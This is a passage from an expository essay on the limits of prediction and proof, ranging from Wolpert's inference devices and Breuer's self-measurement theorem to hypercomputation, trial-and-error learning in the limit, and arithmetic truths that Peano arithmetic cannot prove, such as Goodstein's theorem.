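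In at least one case, noise makes an undecidable problem decidable. The problem concerns games in which two cooperating players who cannot communicate each answer a question from a referee. The players may share entangled particles, which can improve their chances of winning. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such game, whether the players can bring their probability of winning as close to 1 as desired or never above 1/2, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. The players may need ever larger amounts of entanglement to approach the best result. Yangjing Dong and colleagues showed in 2023 that if every entangled pair the players share contains a fixed amount of a certain kind of noise, an algorithm can decide the question, though it may take an extremely long time. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues regard it as an important open question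 which other undecidability results survive realistic noise.

### Coarse descriptions

Physicists seldom want to know everything about a system. They describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and ignore the paths of individual molecules. A system's large-scale behaviour may therefore be predictable even when a question about its details is undecidable. Suppose a sealed box contains a computer running an unknown program. A physicist may have no way to work out whether the program will halt, but can easily predict that the box will weigh the same tomorrow.

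Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, in which each cell in a row changes step by step according to the states of its neighbours. Some of these automata can simulate any Turing machine, so some questions about their long-run behaviour are undecidable. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler automata that reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the small-scale details. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues report that this large-scale behaviour can be predictable, and even decidable, when the full behaviour is not.

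The simpler description works by leaving out the information needed to answer the undecidable question. Whether that matters depends on what a physicist wants to know. The spectral gap, for example, is a large-scale property, yet whether a model has one is still undecidable. In 2022 James Watson, Emilio Onorati and Cubitt also showed that coarse-graining does not always help. They constructed a case of the renormalisation group, a standard method in which physicists repeatedly replace a model with a coarser one, where no algorithm can predict the result of the repeated steps.

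### Equations as approximations

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2020) objects more generally in *Unpredictability, Undecidability, and Uncomputability*, where she argues that uncomputability always comes from something infinite and that nothing real is infinite. Our equations are also only approximations. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids consist of particles that obey quantum mechanics, and a better theory may replace quantum mechanics too. We therefore cannot infer from a theorem about one of these equations whether nature itself is predictable.

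Hossenfelder is right that an undecidable model does not by itself establish a limit in nature. Someone must also show that nature matches the model in the respects that the proof relies on, such as unlimited size or perfect precision. No experiment has shown this for any of the models above. But her claim that nothing real is infinite goes further than the evidence, since nobody knows whether space is infinite or whether time will end. The argument from approximation doesn't settle the question either way, because a better theory could have undecidable questions of its own.

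She also argues that physicists need not worry about independent sentences, because they can settle any that have observable consequences by measurement, adding the result as an axiom, and ignore the rest. This overlooks sentences such as "the particle will never reach the region". That sentence has observable consequences, since a single arrival would refute it, but no finite series of observations can prove it, because it covers every future moment. Physicists face the same difficulty with any law that is supposed to hold at all times, and they accept such laws on good evidence without proof.

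Hossenfelder still thinks the theorems are useful, because physicists work with approximate equations and should know what they can and cannot learn from those equations. The spectral gap theorem, for example, is useful to anyone who simulates small lattices. It rules out a general method for extrapolating to large ones, so physicists need a reason specific to the material to trust that a pattern seen in small lattices will continue.

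## What an observer inside the world can compute and predict

Laplace imagined an all-knowing mind outside the world, but physicists and their computers are part of it, and several writers derive limits on science from this fact alone. Most of their arguments do not involve axioms or proofs, so they avoid Feferman's objection that Gödel sentences are about numbers, not nature.

### Popper's predicting machines

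The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that prediction has limits in Newton's physics as well as in quantum theory. He considered a "predictor", a physical machine that knows every law of nature, can carry out any calculation and is part of the system whose future it calculates. He concluded that no such machine could predict all of its own future states.

Popper argued that a machine cannot predict itself completely, partly because it would also have to predict the states it will pass through while predicting, and so on without end. According to Svozil's *Undecidability everywhere?*, Popper named this problem after Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* similarly concludes that every universal predictor is too slow for some tasks, including predicting its own actions.

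Popper also used Gödel's theorem to argue that a machine cannot work out whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it will then have. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that an engineer could build a machine that answers every mathematical question with an error message, and that this response would be easy to predict.

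Commentators disagree about how much Popper thought he had shown. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, reads him as concluding that the universe is indeterministic. John Maynard Smith, reviewing a later book by Popper in the London Review of Books, says Popper thought nobody could refute determinism and argued only that it does not follow from science. This weaker conclusion is easier to defend, because a future can be fixed even if no machine can calculate it in time.

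### A box that does the opposite

In the 1960s the philosopher Michael Scriven and others found a simpler argument, which needs neither a regress nor Gödel's theorem. Takács illustrates it with a box that has a red bulb and a blue bulb, exactly one of which will light at noon. At 11:59 a predictor must announce which one by pressing a red or a blue button. The predictor knows the laws of nature, the state of every particle and the design of the box, and it has unlimited computing power. But a simple circuit connects the buttons to the bulbs, so that pressing either button lights the bulb of the other color at noon.

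Every announcement is therefore wrong, although nothing in the story is random. Rummens and Cuypers add a rule that the predictor presses blue whenever it finds no correct answer. Everyone, including the predictor, then knows that the red bulb will light. The predictor cannot give the right answer by pressing a button, but it could write "red" on a slip of paper and be right, as long as the paper did not affect the box.

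Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism implies that an observer outside the universe could predict events in it ("external" predictability), but not that a machine within it could ("embedded" predictability). A counterpredictive device, which does the opposite of what it is told it will do, needs only a simple circuit, so it is clearly physically possible. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, also finds it easy to show that such devices are possible.

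Takács objects that Rummens and Cuypers overlook the case in which the predictor and the predicted system are the same. If the box contains its own predictor and always does the opposite of what that predictor calculates, it cannot correctly calculate its own choice before it acts, even if nobody tells it a prediction. An outside observer can still calculate the choice correctly if they do not tell the box the prediction.

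A forecast can come true even when announcing it changes the outcome. For example, suppose a radio station forecasts a traffic delay of x minutes, some drivers stay at home in response, and the actual delay is 60 − x/2 minutes. A forecast of 40 minutes will then come true, because 60 − 20 = 40. The box is different because neither possible announcement would come true. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) cites control theory, the engineering of systems that respond to feedback, to dispute earlier writers' claim that no prediction can allow for the effect of its own disclosure.

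### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert, a computer scientist trained in physics, turned the argument into a theorem that also covers observation and memory. He starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device in this universe has a setup, which includes the question someone asks it, and a conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". Since the device is part of the universe, each history determines both its setup and its conclusion.

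The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every history where the device has that setup.

Wolpert proved that for every device there is some quantity it does not infer. The proof uses the device's own conclusion as that quantity. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your conclusion 'no'?" If the device concludes "yes", the correct answer is "no", and if it concludes "no", the correct answer is "yes", so it is wrong either way.

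The question does not have to mention the device. Suppose the universe is deterministic and the device answers at eleven o'clock. Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at noon, under the laws of physics, if the device answers "yes". "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" is a question about the particles at noon, but no setup guarantees that the device answers it correctly.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, notes that the theorem holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. It also holds if someone stores the correct answer in the device beforehand, because the device must still turn that information into a conclusion.

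Wolpert also proved that at most one of two devices can infer the other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. For example, someone asks Bob whether Alice will answer "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob will answer "no". If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, their answers differ, so they cannot both be right. A group of such devices can therefore include at most one that infers all the others.

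Wolpert proved that for each device there is a quantity it does not infer, but this quantity can differ from one device to the next. He also proved that for any quantity one can define a device that infers it, although he did not show that our universe contains such a device. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* therefore overstates the result when it reports that some quantities are beyond every device in the universe. A device might also have a complete list of the laws and still give a wrong answer about its own conclusion, so the theorem does not imply, as the physicist Philippe Binder suggests in the same article, that physicists can hope only for a "theory of almost everything".

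Scott Aaronson told the magazine that this limit on predictions had always seemed "pretty obvious" to him, and that Laplace would probably have agreed. Wolpert writes that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want a device to answer particular questions, not every possible one. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes (2014)* similarly criticizes Popper's and Wolpert's definitions as better suited to the predictability of the world as a whole than to that of particular processes. The theorem does not prevent an astronomer from predicting an eclipse, since the Moon does not react to the forecast.

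### Measuring a system that includes the observer

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

In a world of three switches, each on or off, one switch could be the observer's entire memory. The world has eight possible states, but the memory has only two. Each memory state is compatible with four states of the world, which the observer cannot tell apart. The observer could use the memory to record the position of either of the other switches, but not both. Real systems are more complicated, but *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse (2008)* gives the same reason for this limit in the classical case, that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent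 ways of varying) than the whole system.

The argument assumes that what observers know depends only on their own present state, and that the system includes something besides them. It does not identify any feature of the world that nobody can measure. In quantum theory, two systems can have correlations that appear only when someone measures both. Breuer derived the more specific result that observers cannot measure such correlations between themselves and an outside system. This restriction does not apply to an observer outside the combined system.

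Breuer's theorem limits knowledge of states, not of laws. Svozil points out that a machine can contain a complete blueprint of itself, as John von Neumann showed in his work on self-reproducing machines. No finite text can contain a full copy of itself plus something more, but a short name or code can stand for a much longer object. A physicist could therefore know all the laws that govern physicists without knowing the position of every atom in his or her own brain.

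### Are physical theories self-referential?

Hawking's main argument in his 2002 lecture also begins with observers inside the universe. He said that "we are not angels, who view the universe from the outside." Since we and our models are part of the universe, he argued, a physical theory refers to itself, as in Gödel's theorem, and one might expect it to be inconsistent or incomplete. Physicists usually treat a theory instead as an abstract model that can contain unlimited detail without affecting what it describes.

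Self-reference alone does not have this effect. "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. A sentence H that is equivalent in Peano arithmetic to "H has a proof" is closer to Gödel's G, but without the "not". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that Peano arithmetic proves every such sentence. A theory can also apply to the physicists who use it without containing anything like G. For example, Newton's law of gravity applies without contradiction to the paper on which someone writes it down.

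Hawking then gave a physical argument that does not need Gödel. A model must store its information in an arrangement of particles, and in quantum theory a particle confined to a region of a given size has a minimum energy. Energy is equivalent to mass, so storing too much information in one place creates a black hole. Hawking and Jacob Bekenstein had found that the information in a black hole is proportional to its surface area, about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre. Laplace's demon would also have to process information, and *Physics without Determinism (2019)* cites Landauer's principle, that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat for every bit it erases.

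If present theories of gravity and heat are right, these limits restrict the size of a calculation, and so how detailed a prediction can be, but they don't make the laws incomplete. Hawking also used the black-hole limit to criticise existing versions of M-theory, which define the wave function at every point of space and therefore assume an infinite density of information. He thought physicists needed a version that respects the limit, and he expected even that version to be incomplete. He based this expectation on past experience with such theories and the analogy with Gödel, rather than on the limit itself.

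Ben-Ya'acov (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories*, develops the self-reference argument further, arguing that any theory of the whole universe must be incomplete. Such a theory must include observers and their choices of what to measure, so it must refer to itself. Adding new principles would not help, because the larger theory would refer to itself too. Newtonian mechanics and Maxwell's theory leave out the observer, so they may be complete. He accepts that using mathematics does not by itself make physics incomplete, since some mathematical theories are complete.

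Moore's particle among mirrors is a counterexample to the claim about Newtonian mechanics. It follows classical laws and nobody observes it, but because it can simulate a computer, any sound formal system that can describe it leaves some questions about its future unsettled.

The rules of Conway's Game of Life fix every step, yet no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run patterns. Ben-Ya'acov's further inference, that an incomplete theory is not deterministic, is therefore mistaken. To apply Gödel's proof, Ben-Ya'acov would also need a sentence of the theory that is equivalent to the claim that the theory cannot prove that sentence. A physicist who observes an electron, or even her own brain, interacts with it physically, and that interaction does not provide such a sentence.

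### The common step

Gödel, Turing, Scriven and Wolpert all use a diagonal construction. They take a method that supposedly gives the right answer in every case, and build a case in which the right answer is the opposite of the one the method gives. Breuer's result can be proved by counting alone, at least in the example of the switches.

| Argument | What produces the limit | Does it need something infinite? | How one might still find the answer |
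|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem | G is true exactly when F does not prove it | Yes | Use a stronger system |
| Halting problem | A program does the opposite of the forecast | Yes | Find a separate proof for the particular program |
| Box with two bulbs | A circuit reverses the announcement | No | Predict without telling the box, or wait until noon |
| Wolpert's theorem | The question reverses the device's conclusion | No | Use another device |
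| Breuer's theorem | A part has fewer states than the whole | No | Measure from outside the system |

The arguments about observers do not express provability in the language of arithmetic, which was the part of Gödel's proof that took him the most work. They involve no axioms, so they do not produce independent sentences. Wolpert even denies that his devices refer to themselves, since the theorem only compares their conclusions with the facts. These arguments also do not produce undecidable problems in Turing's sense. The question about the bulbs has two possible answers, and anyone looking at the box at noon can see which is right.

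### The physical Church–Turing thesis

Wolpert's and Breuer's theorems hold however powerful a computer is. Turing's theorem limits scientists only if they and their instruments cannot compute more than a Turing machine can. The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a person can calculate by following rules, so it does not guarantee this. A stronger claim, the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, is that no physical process can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot.

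If the thesis is true, it also limits how scientists can discover laws. Svozil cites a theorem by E. Mark Gold that no mechanical method can find the law behind every mechanical system by observing its behaviour. A simple version of the argument resembles the box with two bulbs. For any program that predicts the next digit of a sequence of 0s and 1s from the earlier digits, there is a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. An ordinary computer can generate this sequence by running the program, yet the program gets every digit wrong. The program's users don't have to announce its predictions, and they may be outside the system they observe. Another program can predict this sequence perfectly, but it will fail on a different one.

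The physical thesis is a claim about nature, so any mathematical proof of it needs assumptions about physics. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy proved a version for deterministic machines made of discrete parts. He assumed that the parts cannot be arbitrarily small and that influences travel between them at a limited speed. Quantum computers do not satisfy his assumptions, but they do not violate the thesis either. A Turing machine can calculate the probabilities of their results to any accuracy, although it may take exponentially longer.

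If someone tosses a fair coin forever, almost certainly no Turing machine could print the resulting sequence. But the coin does not compute any function that its user chose in advance, so it cannot help decide which programs halt.

The physicist David Deutsch drew a broader conclusion in a 1985 paper that helped found the theory of quantum computing. He argued that we can build calculators and do arithmetic in our heads only because the laws of physics allow objects that behave like numbers under addition and multiplication. Under other laws, different functions might be computable. Deutsch later extended this argument to proof, since checking a proof is a physical process. He did not mean that physics determines which mathematical statements are true. In a world where a machine could test every even number in an hour, people could use it to find out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true,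 but the conjecture's truth would not depend on the machine.

Turing's theorem proves that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. Given Deutsch's point, the further claim that no human will ever have a device that solves it depends on physics.

### Machines stronger than Turing's

Several people have described machines that would solve the halting problem if certain physical conditions held.

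An accelerating machine takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, an eighth for its third and so on. After one second it has completed infinitely many steps, and a lamp could show whether the program it was running ever halted. But Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that a quantum system's energy limits how fast it can move between clearly distinct states. The machine would have to change state arbitrarily fast, so it would need unlimited energy. Hawking's argument implies that in the last tiny fraction of the second it would have enough energy to collapse into a black hole.

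Another kind of machine would contain a physical quantity with an uncomputable value, such as a rod whose length encodes Chaitin's constant. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that idealised neural networks could compute more than Turing machines if their connection strengths were arbitrary real numbers. To use this, engineers would have to set a connection to the right uncomputable value with unlimited precision. The logician Martin Davis objected that such machines produce uncomputable results only because someone put uncomputable information into them.

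General relativity suggests a way for an observer to learn the result of an infinite computation in a finite time, without speeding up the computer. In 2002 Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed using a rotating black hole. An observer falls in while a computer stays outside and searches for ever, for example for a contradiction in ZFC, sending a signal only if it finds one. In the exact mathematical solution for such a black hole, the observer reaches an inner boundary after a finite time by his own watch, and by then signals from the computer's entire infinite future can have reached him. If no signal has arrived by the time he reaches the boundary, ZFC is consistent.

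The observer could not return to tell anyone outside. The computer would also need unlimited memory and energy, and the black hole would have to last forever, but Hawking's work implies that black holes slowly evaporate. The worst difficulty is at the inner boundary, where incoming light gains energy without limit. Physicists expect this to destroy the boundary that the exact solution describes, and probably the observer too.

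Some known equations also seemed to have solutions that no Turing machine could compute. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found in 1981 that the ordinary wave equation can turn a computable starting wave into one whose later values are not all computable. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in 2002 that this noncomputability disappears if one compares waves in a physically more natural way, by measures related to their energy.

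Nobody has built a machine that can solve problems no Turing machine can, and no experiment suggests that one is possible. But physicists cannot rule one out, because they do not yet have a tested theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. Such a machine would still have its own halting problem. Turing's proof also shows that no program using the machine can decide, for every such program, whether it halts.

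It would also be hard to know that the machine worked. Suppose an engineer delivers a sealed device that prints "halts" or "never halts" for any program. Running the program can confirm the answer "halts", but not the answer "never halts". An ordinary computer with a suitable table could reproduce any finite list of correct answers. The owner would have to rely on a physical theory of how the device works, and would be no more certain of a "never halts" answer than of the theory.

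## Unprovable and unknowable

Gödel's theorem produces sentences that a particular formal system can neither prove nor disprove. People know many things without a proof, and a sentence with no proof in one system may have one in another system that they have good reason to trust. So the theorem doesn't support the barrier reading's conclusion that nobody can know whether these sentences are true.

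### Evidence without proof

"This program never halts" has the same logical form as "all ravens are black". One counterexample would refute either claim, but no finite number of favourable cases can prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes such hypotheses as refutable but not verifiable. Their opposites, "this program halts" and "some raven is not black", are verifiable but not refutable.

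People know that copper always conducts electricity, although no finite series of measurements can prove this or any other law of nature. If knowledge required proof, nobody would know any such law, with or without Gödel's theorem.

Mathematicians also have evidence for sentences they have not proved. They trust that ZFC is consistent partly because nobody has found a contradiction in about a century of use. Someone who records the results of enough coin tosses can be almost certain that no short program prints the resulting string, although a given formal system cannot prove this. They can also calculate the chance of being wrong.

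A long run without halting is weaker evidence that a program will run for ever than it may seem. The six-state machine that mxdys found in 2025 halts, but after so many steps that anyone who only watched it would conclude that it runs for ever. The evidence that Antihydra never halts is better because it comes from how the machine works. Nothing in its rule seems to favour the odd numbers that would make it halt. Similarly, a thousand black ravens from one valley are little evidence about the colour of ravens elsewhere unless we have reason to think the valley is typical.

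*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that makes such judgements systematically. It assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including ones about the outputs of computations that are still running, and learns from shorter computations to predict the results of longer ones well before they finish. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen told Wolchover that, because of incompleteness, mathematical truths range from facts beyond doubt to increasingly uncertain hypotheses.

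### Guessing in the limit

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* examined what an inquirer can achieve by giving up certainty. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that keep guessing forever. Such an algorithm solves a problem "in the limit" if, for each question, its guesses eventually settle on the correct answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, studied machines that may change their answer any finite number of times, without signalling which answer is final.

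No ordinary algorithm solves the halting problem, but it is easy to solve in the limit. An inquirer runs the program and guesses "never halts" until it halts, if it ever does, and then changes her guess to "halts". She changes her guess at most once and ends up right about every program. She can tell that she is right about a program that has halted, but not about one that runs for ever. As Putnam put it, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer."

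The five-state machines of the busy beaver game show how someone can be right without knowing it. Suppose that in 1990 a researcher had started all of them at once and guessed, at each step, that the machines still running would never halt. After 47,176,870 steps, all her guesses would have been correct. But nobody could have confirmed this until 2024, when the bbchallenge collaboration proved that no five-state machine halts later than that.

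She could also guess the busy beaver numbers, which no algorithm computes. To guess BB(n), she runs all the n-state machines and names the longest run that has ended so far. Her guess changes only when another machine halts, and there are finitely many machines, so she eventually reaches BB(n) and stays there. The number of changes may grow with n, whereas one change is always enough for the halting problem. Putnam proved that a fixed limit on the number of changes is possible exactly when one can build the question from finitely many halting questions using "and", "or" and "not". For example, "does exactly one of these two programs halt?" needs at most two changes. She starts with "no", switches to "yes" if one program halts, and returns to "no" if the other does too.

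Guessing before there is a proof can lead to a right answer that waiting would never give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two ornithologists. The first concludes from one black raven that all ravens are black, and the second never goes beyond the observations. If all ravens are black, the second never answers the question. The first is eventually right whether or not all ravens are black, because she changes her answer if she sees a raven of another colour.

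Boldness alone is not enough, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds shows. Every emerald seen so far has been green. This fits two hypotheses equally well: that all emeralds are green, and that emeralds examined before some future time are green and all others are blue. Someone who always expects the next emerald to be blue will never settle on "all emeralds are green", even if it is true. Someone who always expects a program to halt at its next step makes the same mistake.

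Kevin Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, connects this with Ockham's razor, the preference for simple answers. In *Uncomputability* (2003), he argues that a version of the razor is useful in both mathematics and science when nobody can be infallible. Suppose someone tries to learn whether a program halts only by watching it run, and she starts with the answer "halts". If the program keeps running, she must at some point switch to "never halts", or she will always be wrong about programs that run for ever. But the program might halt after that, and she would have to switch back. Starting with "never halts", as the razor recommends, avoids this second change.

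### Where guessing fails

Even this kind of inquirer can't answer some questions, such as whether a program halts on every input. Suppose a computable guessing method always settles on the right answer to this question. Then we could write a program D that runs the method on D's own text. Given a number n, D skips the method's first n guesses and halts at the next "no".

If the method settles on "yes", it stops guessing "no" after some point. D then runs forever when n is beyond that point, so "yes" is wrong. If the method settles on "no", D finds a "no" for every n and therefore halts on every input, so "no" is wrong. Since both answers are wrong, no such method exists.

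Putnam showed that a question can be solved in the limit exactly when the answers "yes" and "no" are each equivalent to a sentence of the form "there is a number a such that, for every number b, a and b pass a certain mechanical test". The answer "no" to the question about D has this form, because it means that there is an input a such that, for every b, D has not halted on a after b steps, but the answer "yes" cannot be put in this form.

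The same difficulty can arise in observation. Suppose a birdwatcher wants to know whether white swans will keep turning up for ever. She might see only black swans whenever her current guess is "yes" and only white swans whenever it is "no". She would then be wrong whichever guess she settled on. Her task is easier if she can assume that all but finitely many swans have the same colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's rule for this case is to start with either colour and switch whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans seen so far have the other one. Because the exceptions eventually run out, the guess settles on the right colour.

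Without such an assumption, one can still meet a weaker standard. In *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, Kelly and Schulte (1995) say that a method refutes a hypothesis in the limit if it settles on "no" when, and only when, the hypothesis is false. An inquirer can do this for the hypothesis that a program halts on every input. She runs the program on 0, then on 1, then on 2, guessing "no" while she waits and briefly switching to "yes" each time it halts. If the program gets stuck on some input, she guesses "no" forever. If it halts on every input, she keeps returning to "yes" and never settles on "no".

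These results concern methods that must work for every program. A person can still know that a particular program halts on every input if, for example, it only doubles its input and stops.

### Mathematics and the problem of induction

David Hume separated "relations of ideas", such as truths of mathematics, from "matters of fact", such as whether bread will always nourish us. He held that we can prove the first by thought alone but can never be certain of the second, because future experience might be different. Carnegie Mellon University's *Computational Epistemology* presents Kelly's argument that philosophers drew the main distinction in the wrong place. "Bread will never cease to nourish" and "this program will never halt" can both be refuted but not verified. Some other questions in both mathematics and science can be settled with certainty, and others only in the limit. Kelly thinks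 these differences matter more than whether the evidence comes from calculation or observation.

Programs still differ from bread in that a program's whole text is available from the start, while observations of bread never end. The university's page compares an endless stream of observations to a noodle that you can never finish eating, and a program to a hard sweet that fits in your mouth but never dissolves, because you have the whole text and still cannot get the answer out of it. Kelly considers this difference minor, but it matters to mathematicians. A program's text determines whether it will ever halt, so studying the text may lead to a proof, whereas studying a loaf of bread cannot prove anything about all future loaves.

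Scientists normally test a physical law by deriving a prediction and comparing it with an observation, but Kelly and Schulte proved that a law can sometimes be tested even if no computer can calculate its predictions. For example, suppose that a device takes every program in turn and prints either "never halts" or the exact number of steps after which the program halts. The theory is that all its answers are right. No computer can derive what this theory predicts, because that would solve the halting problem. But a computer can expose any wrong answer by running the programs. If the device prints "500 steps", the computer can check after 500 steps, and if it wrongly prints "never halts", the program will eventually halt.

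This test needs the step counts because if the device printed only "halts" or "never halts", no one would ever detect a wrong "halts". Kelly and Schulte show that the number of possible results matters for other theories too. If a theory predicts every observation and each observation has only finitely many possible results, then a computer that can refute the theory can also derive its predictions. If an observation can be any whole number, a testable theory may have predictions that are much harder to compute than the halting problem.

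### Is convergence knowledge?

Gold's and Putnam's inquirer eventually has a true belief about every program, but there are good reasons to doubt that this always amounts to knowledge. After one step she believes that a program will never halt, and her only evidence is that it has not halted yet. Someone who guessed at random for the first billion steps and then followed her rule would also be right eventually. Convergence therefore puts no limit on how badly an inquirer does at any particular time, including when she has to make a decision.

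Another objection is that she would have believed the same thing if the program were going to halt tomorrow. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that someone knows a fact only if they would not believe it if it were false. Her belief fails this test, but so do ordinary scientific beliefs about the future. If copper were going to stop conducting electricity tomorrow, physicists today would still expect it to keep conducting. Anyone who uses Nozick's condition to deny that we can know a program will never halt must also deny that we know copper will conduct tomorrow.

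Kevin T. Kelly holds on his university home page that a procedure is justified if one can show that no other procedure could do better. No method can find the truth about every program and also guarantee that it will never have to change its answer, so it is unreasonable to demand one. But the best possible method may still not be good enough to give knowledge. Always guessing heads predicts the tosses of a fair coin as well as any method can, but it does not give anyone knowledge that the next toss will be heads.

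The philosopher Ru Ye uses convergence more modestly, to explain why some degrees of belief are rational. It seems reasonable to expect rational people to follow methods that would lead them to the truth, even if they do not yet know it.

An inquirer cannot learn from convergence alone which programs she is right about. To know that a particular program never halts, she needs either evidence about how that program works or a proof, perhaps from axioms beyond the usual ones.

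### Adding consistency statements

Anyone who accepts Peano arithmetic (PA) as true has a reason to accept that it is consistent. If its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, it proves only truths, so it does not prove 0 = 1. PA cannot carry out this argument because it cannot define truth for its own language. A stronger system that also covers sets of numbers can, as Feferman explains in *The impact of the incompleteness theorems on mathematics*. It defines truth for the sentences of PA and shows by induction on the length of proofs that everything PA proves is true. This is how Gödel's higher types settle the sentences he constructed.

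One can also leave the language as it is and add the consistency statement itself as an axiom. This gives a sequence of systems:

- PA₀ is PA.
- PA₁ is PA₀ together with Con(PA₀).
- PA₂ is PA₁ together with Con(PA₁), and so on.
- PA_ω contains the axioms of all these systems.
- PA_(ω+1) is PA_ω together with Con(PA_ω).

The sequence continues, with ω marking the first stage after all the finite ones. If the numbers 0, 1, 2, … satisfy the axioms of PA, every system in the list is consistent, and each proves something the one before it could not.

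A new axiom can be consistent with the old ones and still be false. If PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", because PA cannot refute that sentence. An extension therefore needs some justification beyond consistency. Trust in PA justifies adding Con(PA) but not its negation.

Turing investigated in his doctoral thesis, which he published in 1939, how much this kind of extension can achieve. He proved that, for every true universal arithmetical sentence A, some version of PA_(ω+1) proves A. There are different versions because PA_ω has infinitely many added axioms, so one needs a program to list them, and many programs produce the same list. The statement Con(PA_ω) refers to the list through the program, which makes the following trick possible. (Turing's own rules did not allow him to insert an axiom at will, as step 2 does here, so he used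 a system that refers to itself instead.)

1. Take a true universal sentence A, which says that every number passes some test.
2. Write a program that lists the axioms of PA_ω. Before listing each axiom, the program tests the next number. If a number ever fails, the program lists 0 = 1 as an axiom.
3. Since A is true, no number fails, so the program lists exactly the axioms of PA_ω.
4. Add a new axiom, "the axioms that this program lists are consistent".
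5. If A were false, the program would list 0 = 1. So the new axiom implies A, and the extended system can prove this.

This method cannot show whether A is true. To trust the new axiom, one must already know that the program never lists 0 = 1, which means knowing that A is true. The same steps applied to a false sentence would produce an inconsistent system.

In 1962 Feferman studied a sequence of systems that uses a stronger principle than consistency: if a system proves that 0 has a property, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, then every number has the property. He proved that every true arithmetical sentence has a proof in some system of this sequence. But no algorithm can pick out a series of correct systems that together prove all these truths. If one could, a machine could list all their theorems, giving arithmetic a complete and sound formal system, which Gödel's theorem rules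 out. So people can keep extending PA, but at some stages they need a further reason to trust the description of the next system.

### Gödel's disjunction

A sentence is absolutely undecidable if no justified extension of our axioms could settle it. This is a much stronger condition than independence from PA or ZFC. In a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951, Gödel argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are absolutely undecidable problems about whole numbers, or possibly both.

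Feferman reconstructs the argument in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*. Suppose a Turing machine could list every mathematical sentence that humans could ever prove, given unlimited time. These sentences would be the theorems of some formal system S. By the second incompleteness theorem, S does not prove Con(S), so no human could ever prove it either. Yet Con(S) would be true, and it is a universal arithmetical sentence.

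The argument assumes that S is consistent, and hence that people reasoning with unlimited time and care would never prove a contradiction. It also assumes that everything they could prove forms a definite collection. Real people prove only finitely many sentences, and a machine can list any finite collection. The disjunction is therefore about an idealised mind, and little follows from it about working mathematicians.

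Gödel considered the disjunction mathematically established, but neither half has been proved. Lucas and Penrose defended the first half with an argument that depends on people always being able to recognise a consistent system. On the second half, Rachael Alvir told Wolchover that even the continuum hypothesis provides "very little evidence" of absolute undecidability, because new techniques might still settle it.

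Nobody can ever prove that a particular universal sentence A is absolutely undecidable. Such a proof would imply that Q does not refute A, and a universal sentence that Q does not refute is true. The proof would therefore establish A, so A would not be absolutely undecidable. This argument does not apply to sentences that are not universal, such as the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

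An absolutely undecidable sentence may still be knowable, because people may have good evidence for it without a proof. In Gödel's argument, for example, they might believe Con(S) because nobody had ever found a contradiction in S. But if such evidence were enough to justify a new axiom, the sentence would not be absolutely undecidable.

### Two theorems that PA cannot prove

Mathematicians know some truths that PA cannot prove. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein studied sequences that can begin with any whole number. To get the second term, one writes the first as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way, then replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. To get the third, one writes the second with powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on.

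The sequence that starts with 3 is short: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. In the sequence that starts with 4, the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, because 4 = 2². Written in powers of 3, 26 is 2 · 3² + 2 · 3 + 2, so the next number is 2 · 4² + 2 · 4 + 2 − 1 = 41. The sequence continues with 60, 83 and 109. It eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. The proof replaces the changing base with ω, which here stands for something larger than every whole number:

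| Number | Base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 3 | ω² · 2 + ω · 2 + 2 |
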